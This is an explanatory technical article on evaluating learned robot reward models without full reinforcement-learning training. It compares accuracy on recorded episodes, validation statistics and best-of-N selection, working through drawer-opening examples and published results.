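# Cheaper tests of learned robot rewards than full reinforcement-learning training

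## Why is full reinforcement learning an expensive way to test a robot's reward?

A robot arm that opens a drawer on command runs a policy, a program that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands several times a second. One recorded attempt, from the first movement until the drawer is open or time runs out, is a rollout (robotics papers also use "trajectory" and "episode"). Engineers train policies in two main ways. In behavior cloning, people steer the arm through the task by remote control, and a supervised-learning algorithm fits the policy to their recorded actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the arm tries to open the drawer itself, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the policy so that high-reward behavior becomes more frequent.

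In symbols, RL looks for the policy π that maximizes

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the average E runs over the rollouts that π produces. In many robot experiments the only reward comes at the end of the episode. Maximizing V(π) then amounts to making that last number high and reaching it soon.

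To reward a robot for opening a drawer, a person can watch every attempt and press a key when the drawer opens, or an engineer can fit a sensor and write a rule that turns its readings into a reward. Either way, the next task needs the same work again. A reward model is a learned replacement for the person or the rule. It takes a recording of the robot and a description of the task, and returns a score. Most recent reward models build on a vision-language model (VLM), a network that accepts images or video together with text.

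The score comes in several forms. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned VLMs to take an instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and a video of a rollout, and to score the progress in the final state from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, added extra tokens to a VLM's input and attached small networks to them. These networks produce a progress estimate between 0 and 1 for each frame, a probability that the task is complete, and, when the input holds two videos, a preference for one of them. In the *Robometer* robot experiments, an episode counted as a success once the completion probability passed 0.6.

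Such scores can be badly wrong on easy cases. Lee and colleagues tried Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, as a reward model for the drawer task. It gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the gripper slid off to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. The most direct way to find out how much a reward model's mistakes matter is to train a policy against it and count how often the drawer opens. Full training means running RL until performance stops improving and then evaluating the policy.

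### What one full test costs

The published runs below give an idea of how much robot time reinforcement learning takes. They all use DSRL, an algorithm designed to need little data, which Wagenmaker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL freezes a pretrained policy that converts random noise into actions, and learns only which noise to feed it.

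| Source | Task on a real arm | Training | Evaluation of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Open a drawer; move a toy monkey onto a towel | 6,000 steps per task, at most 70 steps per episode, after 20 warm-up rollouts | 20 trials |
| Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues | Take a bowl out of a dish rack | 10,000 steps, about 40 minutes | 20 trials |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Put a cube in a bowl | 3,500 steps, about 40 episodes | 10 trials |
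| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Turn on a toaster | About 11,000 steps, 80 episodes | 20 trials |

Forty minutes may understate how long training to a plateau takes, because these runs had a fixed budget of steps. Every run also began with a policy that already succeeded now and then, and learning without that head start can be far slower. *SafeExplorer* (2026) equates 8 million training steps for a simulated walking robot to about 111 hours on hardware. The same comparison cites a real-world locomotion study that needed roughly 20 minutes, so training time varies enormously across methods and tasks.

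Failed attempts also take up robot time. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, joint travel (a stand-in for wear) and human interventions for every attempt by a small home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. The arm's first unattended session lasted ten minutes and included 11 episodes. Failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds in which a policy was controlling the arm, or 56%, because a success ended the episode after 18 to 40 seconds while a failure could run to the limit of about 48. Most failures in an RL run happen near the start. On the drawer task, for example, Lee and colleagues began with a policy that succeeded in 10% of trials.

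After each attempt, somebody has to push the drawer shut again. Researchers call this a reset, and it is often the reason a person has to stay with the robot. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe their RL runs as automatic because the reward model supplied the rewards and decided when an episode had succeeded, but a person still had to reset the scene. Telrandhe and Sharma avoided most resets by alternating two policies that undo each other's work. A person still had to step in once in those ten minutes, and this method requires a second policy that closes the drawer as reliably as the first opens it.

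Evaluating the trained policy then takes more trials and more resets. Twenty trials per policy is common, but too few to distinguish a reward that leads to 80% success from one that leads to 90%. If a policy opens the drawer in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 58% to 92%. For 18 of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%. Tighter comparisons need many more trials. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 2,550 real evaluation episodes to compare ways of collecting robot data on three tasks.

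RL results also vary with the random seed, which sets the initial network weights and the exploratory noise. Simulated runs are easy to repeat, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained five seeds for each reward model they compared in simulation. On a physical robot, each additional seed requires another full training run.

All of this has to be repeated for every candidate reward. Lee and colleagues compared three reward sources on two tasks, in six runs totaling 36,000 robot steps. With at most 70 steps per episode, the runs took at least 516 training episodes. Evaluating the six trained policies and the starting policy for each task took another 160 trials. They also scored 22 VLMs on recorded episodes. Training policies with all 22 on both tasks would have taken 44 runs with one seed each, or 220 with five.

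Simulation replaces time on a real robot with engineering and computing time. For a drawer-opening task, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports about one working day to build the simulator, which three other tasks shared, and 9.43 hours of unattended RL on two H100 processors. That is a good trade for many purposes, but a reward model tested this way scores rendered images, so the test may miss mistakes that depend on real lighting, clutter or camera placement.

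### Why the trained policy is an imperfect verdict

If the policy still can't open the drawer after all this training, the reward may be to blame, or something else may be. Wagenmaker and colleagues ran two algorithms on the cube task with the same 0-or-1 reward for 3,500 steps each. RLPD, an established method that mixes human demonstrations with new experience, ended with 0 successes in 10 trials, even when a person stepped in during training to correct it. DSRL started from a policy that succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and ended at 9 of 10. The reward was sound, but someone who saw only the RLPD runs could have concluded that it was useless.

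The range of starting positions can matter as much. Ankile and colleagues found that, in simulation, RLPD reached 84% on a task when the objects started within a narrow area and 0% when they started across a broad one.

Exploration is another cause. If the arm never touches the handle, even a perfectly accurate success verdict is 0 for every rollout. The algorithm then has nothing to learn from, and the run doesn't show how the reward would have scored an open drawer. Whether this happens depends largely on the starting policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues found in simulation that DSRL still worked with starting policies cloned from clumsy demonstrations, though more slowly with the worst of them, as long as the policy sometimes solved the task.

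Unstable training can make a good reward look poor, and a flawed reward can look strong when the policy exploits its errors, according to *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026). Two surveys of robot reward models similarly find that a policy's result depends on more than the reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists exploration, policy architecture, reset design and the dynamics of the environment among the other influences, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds initialization and optimization.

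A partial remedy is to hold everything but the reward fixed and include a run with the best reward available. Lee and colleagues did this, using the same algorithm settings for each reward model and a human labeler as the reference. The human reward brought the drawer policy to 90% and the toy-monkey policy to 75%. Their own 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 80% and 50%, which are best judged against those figures rather than 100%. The resulting ranking is still specific to one algorithm and one starting policy.

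### The cheap alternative: scoring recordings

Static accuracy is the test that needs the fewest resources. Researchers run the reward model on a fixed set of recorded episodes and compare its output with reference labels, so no robot has to move. They mostly use three metrics for this comparison.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and reference scores. If four drawer videos have reference scores of 5, 1, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 5, 3, 3 and 5, the errors are 0, 2, 0 and 1, so the MAE is 3/4 = 0.75. On the 1-to-5 scale of Lee and colleagues, the best of their 22 models had an MAE of 0.665. MAE treats overrating and underrating alike, but they harm RL in different ways. A high score for a shut drawer trains the robot to make the wrong movement, while a low score for an open one weakens the signal for the right movement.

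Value-order correlation (VOC) measures whether predicted progress rises with time, usually in videos of successful attempts. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compute it as the Pearson correlation between each frame's position in time and its predicted progress, so it ranges from -1 to 1. If a model assigns 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 to four evenly spaced frames of an opening drawer, the VOC is 0.88; the dip at the third frame lowers the correlation. VOC's weakness is that a model can score well without using the video. Liang, Lin and colleagues included a control that returns only the elapsed time, and it scored 1.000, higher than every real reward model they tested.

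Kendall's tau compares whole attempts. Researchers take several videos of the same task whose true order they know, such as a failed attempt, a partial one and a success, and check whether the final scores put each pair in the right order. The variant called tau-a is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. If the task is opening a drawer and the final scores are 0.2 for the failure, 0.7 for the half-open drawer and 0.6 for the open one, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau-a is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong, so equal scores for the half-open and the open drawer would give 2/3. The elapsed-time control gets a tau-a of zero because every video ends at the same value.

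The metrics can therefore give different impressions of the same model. On videos from robots and scenes outside the training data, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured a VOC of 0.88 for the larger RoboReward model and 0.94 for their own, which looks nearly tied. On tau-a the gap was wider, 0.47 against 0.64. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that policies performed better when trained with reward models that had lower MAE. But whichever metric is used, a test on fixed recordings is limited because the reward model scores behavior that it did not help produce.

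### Four tests in between

Some procedures fall between scoring recordings and full training because the reward influences what happens next, or because someone inspects the resulting behavior. They differ in the resources they need and in optimization pressure, meaning how far a procedure pushes behavior toward whatever the reward scores highly. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that a reward has to be more faithful to the task as this pressure grows. Picking the best of several finished rollouts only requires the reward to rank them correctly, whereas RL steers the policy toward any behavior that scores well, including behavior nobody had recorded.

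| Test | Procedure | New robot data | Labels from people or simulator | Training | Optimization pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Keep the rollout with the highest score out of N and check its true quality | N rollouts per starting position, or none if recordings already hold several attempts | True outcomes of the chosen rollouts, and of the others as a baseline | None | Low, growing with N |
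| Reward-filtered behavior cloning | Clone only the rollouts that score highly, then run the resulting policy | Evaluation trials, given a stock of mixed-quality recordings | Outcomes of the evaluation trials | One supervised run per reward | Moderate: the policy copies one round of selection |
| Short fine-tuning run | Start RL against the reward and stop well before convergence | Training rollouts with resets, plus evaluation trials | Outcomes of the evaluation trials | RL, cut short | High, growing with each update |
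| Success-detector check | A model passes or fails each rollout, and people review a sample of its verdicts | None for stored rollouts, otherwise a fresh batch from the policy | True outcomes for the reviewed sample | None, if a detector exists | None of its own; the rollouts reflect whatever trained the policy |
| Full training, for comparison | RL until performance stops improving | All training rollouts with resets, plus evaluation trials | Outcomes of the evaluation trials | Complete RL run, repeated per seed | Highest |

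The shut drawer that scored 5 out of 5 illustrates the last column. In a recorded test set, that score is one error in an average. In best-of-N, the error does harm only if one of the N rollouts ends that way, and that rollout may then be chosen over one that opened the drawer. Filtering puts the failed rollout into the training data, so the cloned policy learns to imitate it along with the real successes. Under RL, the error can reinforce itself, because each high score for sliding off the handle makes the policy more likely to slide off again, which may earn another 5.

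## How well does accuracy on recorded episodes predict the trained policy?

An engineer choosing a reward for the drawer task will usually score the candidates on recordings first, because that takes very little compute. Lee and colleagues studied whether accuracy on held-out recordings predicts later RL performance, and they conclude that it is an effective signal. Their results suggest that large differences in accuracy predict differences in the trained policies' performance, but there is very little evidence about small differences, which are the ones an engineer usually has to judge.

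### What a validation study has to measure

Researchers need several reward models, and two numbers for each, to test whether a score that doesn't require full training predicts the outcome of that training. The score c could be the MAE with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The outcome s is the true success rate of a policy fully trained against that reward model, with the same algorithm, starting policy and training budget every time. A study of n reward models on one task yields n pairs of c and s.

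Kendall's tau, which the previous section applied to videos, also works for reward models. A pair of models counts as right when c and s put them in the same order. Lee and colleagues instead report the Pearson correlation r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

An engineer who will deploy only one reward cares less about the whole ranking than about the model at the top. Selection regret measures the success lost by trusting the cheap score:

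regret = (highest s among all candidates) − (s of the candidate with the highest c)

Suppose five reward models lead to policies that succeed in 80%, 75%, 40%, 30% and 20% of attempts. One test ranks the first two correctly and reverses the order of the other three. Its tau is 0.4, but its regret is zero because it still ranks the best model first. Another test puts the 40% model first and leaves the rest in order. Its tau is higher, at 0.6, but an engineer who uses its top-ranked model gets a policy with a success rate 40 percentage points below the best.

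Researchers only ever estimate s, and with the usual 20 trials the estimate is rough. If a policy succeeds in a share p of n trials, the Wilson interval for its true success rate is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten successes in 20 trials give an interval from 30% to 70%.

Sampling noise in the measured success rates makes a good predictor look worse than it is. Suppose policies trained with many different reward models had true success rates averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Running 20 trials per policy would add sampling noise of about 10 points. A score that tracked true success perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.89 with the measured rates.

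Noise also inflates regret. If ten policies all had a true success rate of 50% and each was run for 20 trials, the highest observed success rate would average 67%. Choosing any other policy would seem to reduce success, even though all ten were equally good. Running fresh trials of both the apparent winner and the policy selected by accuracy on recorded episodes corrects this.

Correlations estimated from a few reward models are also imprecise. The usual confidence interval for r comes from Fisher's transformation, ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.8 from ten reward models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95. Ten models are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a test with a true correlation of 0.4, which would be a poor guide, from an excellent one with 0.9. Yet ten reward models on two tasks with three seeds each already require 60 full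 training runs, so simulation is the natural place for such a study.

### The simulation result: r = 0.83

Lee and colleagues worked in Robomimic, a simulator in which a robot arm lifts a cube (Lift), moves a can (Can) or fits a square nut onto a peg (Square). They divided true task progress from the simulator into five levels and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, to predict the level from a video of the episode. They tested the untuned model and checkpoints saved at several stages of fine-tuning. For each, they measured the MAE on held-out simulated episodes, then trained a policy with DSRL until it converged, using the model's predictions as the reward. Accuracy, which they define as the largest possible MAE minus the model's own, correlated with policy performance at r = 0.83.

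They had chosen the five-level score after an earlier comparison on the same three tasks, with three seeds per condition. Policies trained on a VLM's learned progress rewards, whether continuous or in five levels, did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own success signal. Policies trained on a learned 0-or-1 success reward did clearly worse. The format of a reward can therefore change how well the policy performs, and a model's MAE on a 1-to-5 scale doesn't show how it would compare with a model that outputs only pass or fail.

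Lee and colleagues report a single correlation coefficient, 0.83, for all three tasks and don't state in the text how many points it summarizes, so its precision is unclear. Five checkpoints on each of three tasks would give 15 points and a Fisher interval from 0.55 to 0.94, if the points were independent. If the same five checkpoints were used for every task, the effective number of independent points would be between five and 15. With five, the interval would run from −0.20 to 0.99.

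Combining tasks can also create a correlation that exists in none of them. In the invented example below, the more accurate reward model within each task trains the slightly worse policy.

| Task | Reward model | MAE | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | A | 0.3 | 90% |
| Drawer | B | 0.4 | 92% |
| Drawer | C | 0.5 | 94% |
| Toaster | A | 0.9 | 40% |
| Toaster | B | 1.0 | 42% |
| Toaster | C | 1.1 | 44% |

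Within each task, accuracy and success correlate at exactly −1. Across all six rows they correlate at 0.95, because the drawer is easier both to open and to judge. Something similar may have happened in Robomimic. Fitting a nut onto a peg is harder than lifting a cube, and if a VLM also judges progress on the nut task less accurately, that would raise the pooled correlation. Pooling can also lower the correlation when tasks differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the reward model. The engineer needs the correlation within a task, which researchers can get by calculating it separately for each task or by subtracting each task's average accuracy and success from its values before pooling.

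The choice of reward models to compare matters as much. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run differ mainly in how much they have learned. A later checkpoint will tend to have a lower MAE, fewer failures scored as successes and steadier scores across camera views, so almost any measure of quality would correlate with how well the resulting policies perform. Finished models from different developers can have the same MAE but make different mistakes. One may rate every success a point too low, while another occasionally gives full marks to a failed attempt, such as one that leaves the drawer shut.

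Including an untuned model also widens the range of accuracy, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, then among candidates whose accuracy varies only u times as much as in the full set, the correlation falls from r to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This effect can be severe on the RoboReward benchmark, the 2,831 recordings on which Lee and colleagues scored their 22 VLMs. The MAEs range from 0.665 to 1.607, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The nine models ranked fifth to thirteenth lie between 0.851 and 0.943, with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so u is about 0.1. Even if r were 0.83 across all 22 models, it would be only about 0.15 among those nine. MAE would still rule out the worst models, but it would be nearly useless for choosing within the middle group. A test that takes more resources is most useful if it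 can rank models this close together.

### The evidence from real arms

Lee and colleagues trained policies on a WidowX, a small six-jointed arm, against three reward sources. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals to their results, which come from 20 trials per policy.

| Reward | Benchmark MAE | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
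| Human labeler | – | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |

The learned reward with the lower MAE trained the better policy on both tasks, so choosing between the two models by MAE had zero regret. The other model's policy scored 40 points lower on the monkey task and 35 points lower on the drawer task. Combining the Wilson intervals by Newcombe's method gives a range for the true difference of 12 to 61 points on the monkey task and 5 to 58 on the drawer task, so the gap is probably not just luck in the trials. It is unclear from the trials whether the human reward was better than RoboReward 8B, because the intervals for that difference include zero on both tasks, running from −5 to 49 points on the monkey task and from −13 to 33 on the drawer task.

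These intervals cover only chance variation in the evaluation trials. Lee and colleagues mention no repeated training runs, so the variation between seeds is unknown. A bigger limitation is that there are only two reward models, so a random guess would pick the better one half the time. The second task adds some confidence, but less than a second pair of models would, since the same model may be better at everything. The human row is not a directly comparable third point, because the labeler gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while both VLMs gave progress scores from 1 to 5.

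Lee and colleagues ran RL only with RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but a comparison with GPT-5 mini would have been more informative. This OpenAI model came second on the benchmark with an MAE of 0.691, just behind RoboReward 8B. The overall figure averages over many robots and scenes. The part most relevant to the drawer is a set of 100 episodes from Bridge, a collection of WidowX recordings in household scenes that was also used to train the starting policy for the RL runs. On those episodes GPT-5 mini had an MAE of 0.530, against 0.770 for RoboReward 8B and 1.000 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Training a policy with GPT-5 mini as well would have shown whether the overall MAE or the Bridge MAE better predicts the RL result.

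The kind of failure in the recordings matters too. Most source datasets contain only successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues made failures by pairing a video with an instruction it doesn't fulfill or by cutting it off early. Only the RoboArena part of the benchmark, 1,000 episodes from evaluations of robot policies, contains real failed attempts. When the researchers trained their 4-billion-parameter model without the manufactured failures, its overall MAE rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its MAE on RoboArena hardly changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. A policy in training fails the way RoboArena robots do, by slipping off handles and dropping things, which is a reason to give that subset more weight, but RoboArena uses only one type of robot. Lee and colleagues report no policies trained with rewards from either version, so we don't know which MAE better predicts the trained policy.

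Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared a second pair of reward models on a real arm, their own Robometer and the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model. On their recordings from unfamiliar scenes, Robometer beat this smaller RoboReward model on both VOC and tau, as it had beaten the larger one. RL with Robometer also produced better policies. From a starting policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts, it reached 85% on taking a bowl out of a dish rack, compared with 55% for RL with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, in which the arm puts corn in a pot and then puts the lid on, RL reached 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. The reward model also ended the episodes, so an error could cut an attempt short as well as misjudge it. Metrics on complete recordings don't measure the damage from stopping early.

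### When the metrics disagree

The same two research groups rank the two RoboReward models differently. On the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model is clearly more accurate than the smaller one, with an MAE of 0.665 against 0.845. On the recordings of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, the two models have the same VOC, and the smaller one has a slightly higher tau, 0.50 against 0.47. It is therefore misleading to treat "accuracy on recorded episodes" as a single predictor, since the ranking depends on the metric and the recordings.

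Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the metrics give different results, though it does not quite show which one to trust. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks. They trained their simplest model only to predict progress, using 1,709 successful demonstrations. They trained a second version on the same demonstrations but also to predict which of two videos better fulfilled the instruction. Because these demonstrations included no failures, the worse video had to come from a different task or from a success partly played backwards. For a third version, they added 1,929 failed attempts. They tested all three on LIBERO-90, a set of tasks that were not in any of the models' training data.

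| Training of the reward model | VOC | Kendall's tau | Gap in final score, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Adding preferences worsened VOC from 0.96 to 0.90 but improved tau from 0.63 to 0.74. Tau is probably the better guide for RL, because the algorithm has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones and VOC is computed only on successes. The gap in final scores also supports this. With progress training alone, a success ended only 0.11 higher than a failure on a scale from 0 to 1, so the policy gets little extra reward for finishing the task.

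Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then trained policies from scratch in simulation on two of the unseen tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. They ran five seeds for each reward model and evaluated every policy on 25 episodes after each 5,000 training steps. They chose tasks on which RL with a plain success signal eventually reaches nearly 100% success, so the comparison measures learning speed. Policies learned faster with the reward model trained with failed attempts than with either of the simpler versions, and they needed only a quarter to half as much experience as with the plain success signal.

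They take this to confirm that better metrics lead to better policies. But the winning model was best on all three metrics, so we can't tell from its success which metric predicted it. Comparing the other two models would be more informative because VOC and tau rank them differently, but they don't say in the text which model learned faster. Even a clear result would come from only one comparison on two tasks.

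Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a different weakness of VOC in *ViVa*, where they built a value model from a video generator. A value model estimates from the current camera images how well an attempt is going. The RL method they used, RECAP, compares the estimates before and after a stretch of movement. The difference, called the advantage, determines which movements the algorithm reinforces. Lv and colleagues warn that nearly uniform values can correlate well with time while the advantages collapse to zero.

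This is because correlation ignores scale. If a model gives four evenly spaced frames of an opening drawer the values 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, the VOC is a perfect 1, the same as for 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Yet opening the drawer changes the value by only 0.003 in total, and a flicker in the lighting might change it by more. Multiplying all the values by 300 would not help, because it would enlarge the flicker's effect too.

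Lv and colleagues therefore also tested the value at particular moments. For each of three tasks, they took 50 held-out episodes, marked the frames where the robot reached a milestone or made an error, and checked whether the value moved in the right direction. They compared their model with a VLM-based value model patterned on the one in π*₀.₆, the system that introduced RECAP. They also trained robot policies with both models.

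| Task | Correlation: VLM / ViVa | Errors detected: VLM / ViVa | Policy success: VLM / ViVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a shirt | 0.740 / 0.984 | 50% / 100% | 70% / 90% |
| Pack a box | 0.946 / 0.868 | 51% / 61% | 60% / 70% |
| Tidy a paper roll | 0.926 / 0.952 | 67% / 78% | 60% / 80% |

On the box task, the model with the higher correlation trained the worse policy. This reversal may be chance, because all the success rates are multiples of 10%, and if each policy had ten trials, the difference between 60% and 70% is a single attempt. The model that detected a larger share of errors trained the better policy on all three tasks. On the shirt task, the VLM's values correlated with time at 0.740, even though on average they fell at marked milestones and rose at marked errors.

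These three pairs of learned models give seven comparisons on real robots, with two tasks from Lee and colleagues, two from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, and three from Lv and colleagues. In six of the seven, the model that scored better on recordings also trained the better policy, if one counts MAE for the first pair, VOC or tau for the second and correlation with time for the third. But in all seven, the better policy came from the model the paper introduced, so always choosing that model would have predicted the results better than the metrics did. In a fairer test, someone with no model of their own would fix the metric in advance and train policies against several finished models, including some with nearly equal scores on that metric.

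### Better fit without a better policy

In one group of simulated tasks, better reward models made hardly any difference to the trained policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared its method for learning rewards with four established ones on 12 tasks, including running with simulated legs, twirling a pen in a robotic hand and navigating a maze. Each method could make 60 queries about which of two pieces of behavior was better, and a program answered them using the task's true reward, with some noise. The reward models were small networks that took the simulator's state as input, so this is evidence about learned rewards in general, not about VLMs watching video.

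Zhou and Biyik measured fit by the log-likelihood that each reward model assigned to held-out answers. Their own method matched or beat the others on average. They then used the reward models to label a fixed dataset for each task and trained policies on it by offline RL, which learns only from recorded data. With five seeds per condition, the policies from all the actively trained reward models converged to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward.

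One explanation is that all the rewards were already good enough. If five reward models all lead to policies close to the best that the dataset allows, those policies will perform about equally well even if the models differ in accuracy. A validation study on such tasks would find near-zero correlation between accuracy and policy performance, but also near-zero regret, so the engineer could safely choose the cheapest model.

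The measure of fit may also have included differences that don't matter for the policy. In the standard model of such answers, the probability that a person prefers behavior A to behavior B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

where R is the total reward of each piece of behavior and β sets how consistent the person is. If β = 1 and the true difference in reward is 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. A reward model that triples every reward predicts 95%, and its average log-likelihood on such questions falls from −0.58 to −0.86. But tripling every reward leaves the best policy exactly as it was. The same holds for MAE when episodes have equal length and the reward comes at the end. A model that gives every failure a 2 and every success a 4, where the true scores are 1 and 5, has an MAE of 1 and still favors the right policy. A model that scores perfectly except for giving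 one failure in ten a 5 has an MAE of only 0.2 on an even mix of successes and failures, and it may teach the robot to fail in that one way.

Zhou and Biyik's use of offline RL is another reason for caution. Their algorithm, implicit Q-learning, learns from actions already in the dataset, so the policy has little chance to discover new behavior that a faulty reward overrates. A robot that learns from its own attempts could discover such behavior in any episode. The same five reward models might therefore have led to quite different policies if each policy had collected its own data.

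## What does choosing the best of N robot trajectories test?

Best-of-N selection tests whether a reward model can pick out the best of several attempts by the same policy. For example, an engineer with a drawer-opening policy and several candidate reward models can run the policy a few times, take the attempt that each reward model scores highest, and check whether the drawer ended up open. This is closer to what RL requires than scoring old recordings, because the attempts come from the policy the engineer wants to improve. Since nothing is trained, poor exploration or an unstable training run can't distort the result.

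### The procedure

The obvious way to run the test wastes robot time. If N is 4, the engineer runs the policy four times, takes the top-scoring rollout and learns about one success or failure. It is better to collect one larger pool and reuse it:

1. Run one fixed policy M times on the task, with M well above N, and record every rollout.
2. Label the true outcome of each rollout once, by eye or from the simulator.
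3. Let each reward model score all M rollouts, and sort them from highest to lowest score.
4. For each reward model, compute how often the top-scoring rollout would be a success if someone drew N rollouts from the pool at random.

Nobody has to go through the draws one by one. The rollout ranked i-th wins a draw exactly when the draw contains it and takes its other N − 1 members from the M − i rollouts ranked below it. There are C(M − i, N − 1) such draws out of C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

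best-of-N success = Σᵢ sᵢ · C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this estimator for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It is unbiased because any N rollouts from a pool of independent attempts have the same distribution as N fresh ones.

Suppose the pool holds ten drawer attempts, three of them successful, and N is 4. There are C(10, 4) = 210 possible draws. One reward model ranks the successes 1st, 3rd and 6th.

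| Rank | Outcome | Draws won, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 84 |
| 2 | Failure | 56 |
| 3 | Success | 35 |
| 4 | Failure | 20 |
| 5 | Failure | 10 |
| 6 | Success | 4 |
| 7 | Failure | 1 |
| 8 to 10 | Failure | 0 |

The reward model ranks a success highest in 84 + 35 + 4 = 123 draws, so best-of-4 success is 59%. Choosing at random gives 30%, the success rate of the pool. A perfect ranking would put a success first in 175 draws, or 83%, because the other 35 contain none. The reward model therefore achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over random choice.

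A single false positive can undo most of this gain. If a failure at the bottom of the list had instead received the highest score, like the shut drawer that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 5 out of 5, the successes would fall to 2nd, 4th and 7th place. Best-of-4 success would then drop from 59% to 37%.

Reward models with few score levels produce many ties. It is fair to give each tied rollout the average weight of the places the tie covers. If the top three rollouts in the example had all scored 5, each would count for (84 + 56 + 35)/3 = 58.3 draws, and the result would be 57%.

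Ten rollouts can illustrate the method but are too few to base a decision on. The top-ranked rollout has a weight of N/M, which is 40% here. Statisticians often estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 3.7 rollouts for this pool. A pool of 100 is equivalent to about 43 equally weighted rollouts at N = 4 but only about 11 at N = 16, so a large N needs a much larger pool. Comparisons between reward models are usually somewhat more reliable than each model's own estimate, since all the models rank the same rollouts.

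### Why one pool can test many reward models

The labels record what happened to the drawer, so they don't depend on the reward model. Once they exist, testing another model takes only computing time.

With the limit of 70 steps per episode that Lee and colleagues used, collecting a pool of 100 drawer attempts takes at most 7,000 robot steps, slightly more than one of their 6,000-step training runs. The pool could test all 22 VLMs that they scored on recordings. The same labels can be used for every N up to M.

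The pool of attempts goes out of date when the engineer retrains the policy. The new policy will fail in different ways, so ranking the old attempts may no longer show which reward model can judge the new ones.

### How much optimization pressure best-of-N applies

Selecting the best of N rollouts changes the distribution of behavior, as a slightly different policy would. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old one. This divergence is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, and it is zero if selection changes nothing.

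For best-of-N the calculation is short. Let u be the share of the policy's rollouts that score below a given rollout, so that u is 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. Selection makes a rollout at position u more frequent by a factor of N·u^(N−1). The average of log u among the selected rollouts is −1/N, so

KL = log N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this divergence is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Pressure grows so slowly with N that reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 rollouts per selection.

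The derivation assumes that no two rollouts tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. The gap matters for coarse robot rewards. If a pass/fail reward accepts 30% of rollouts and the engineer picks at random among ties, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.45 rather than the formula's 0.64.

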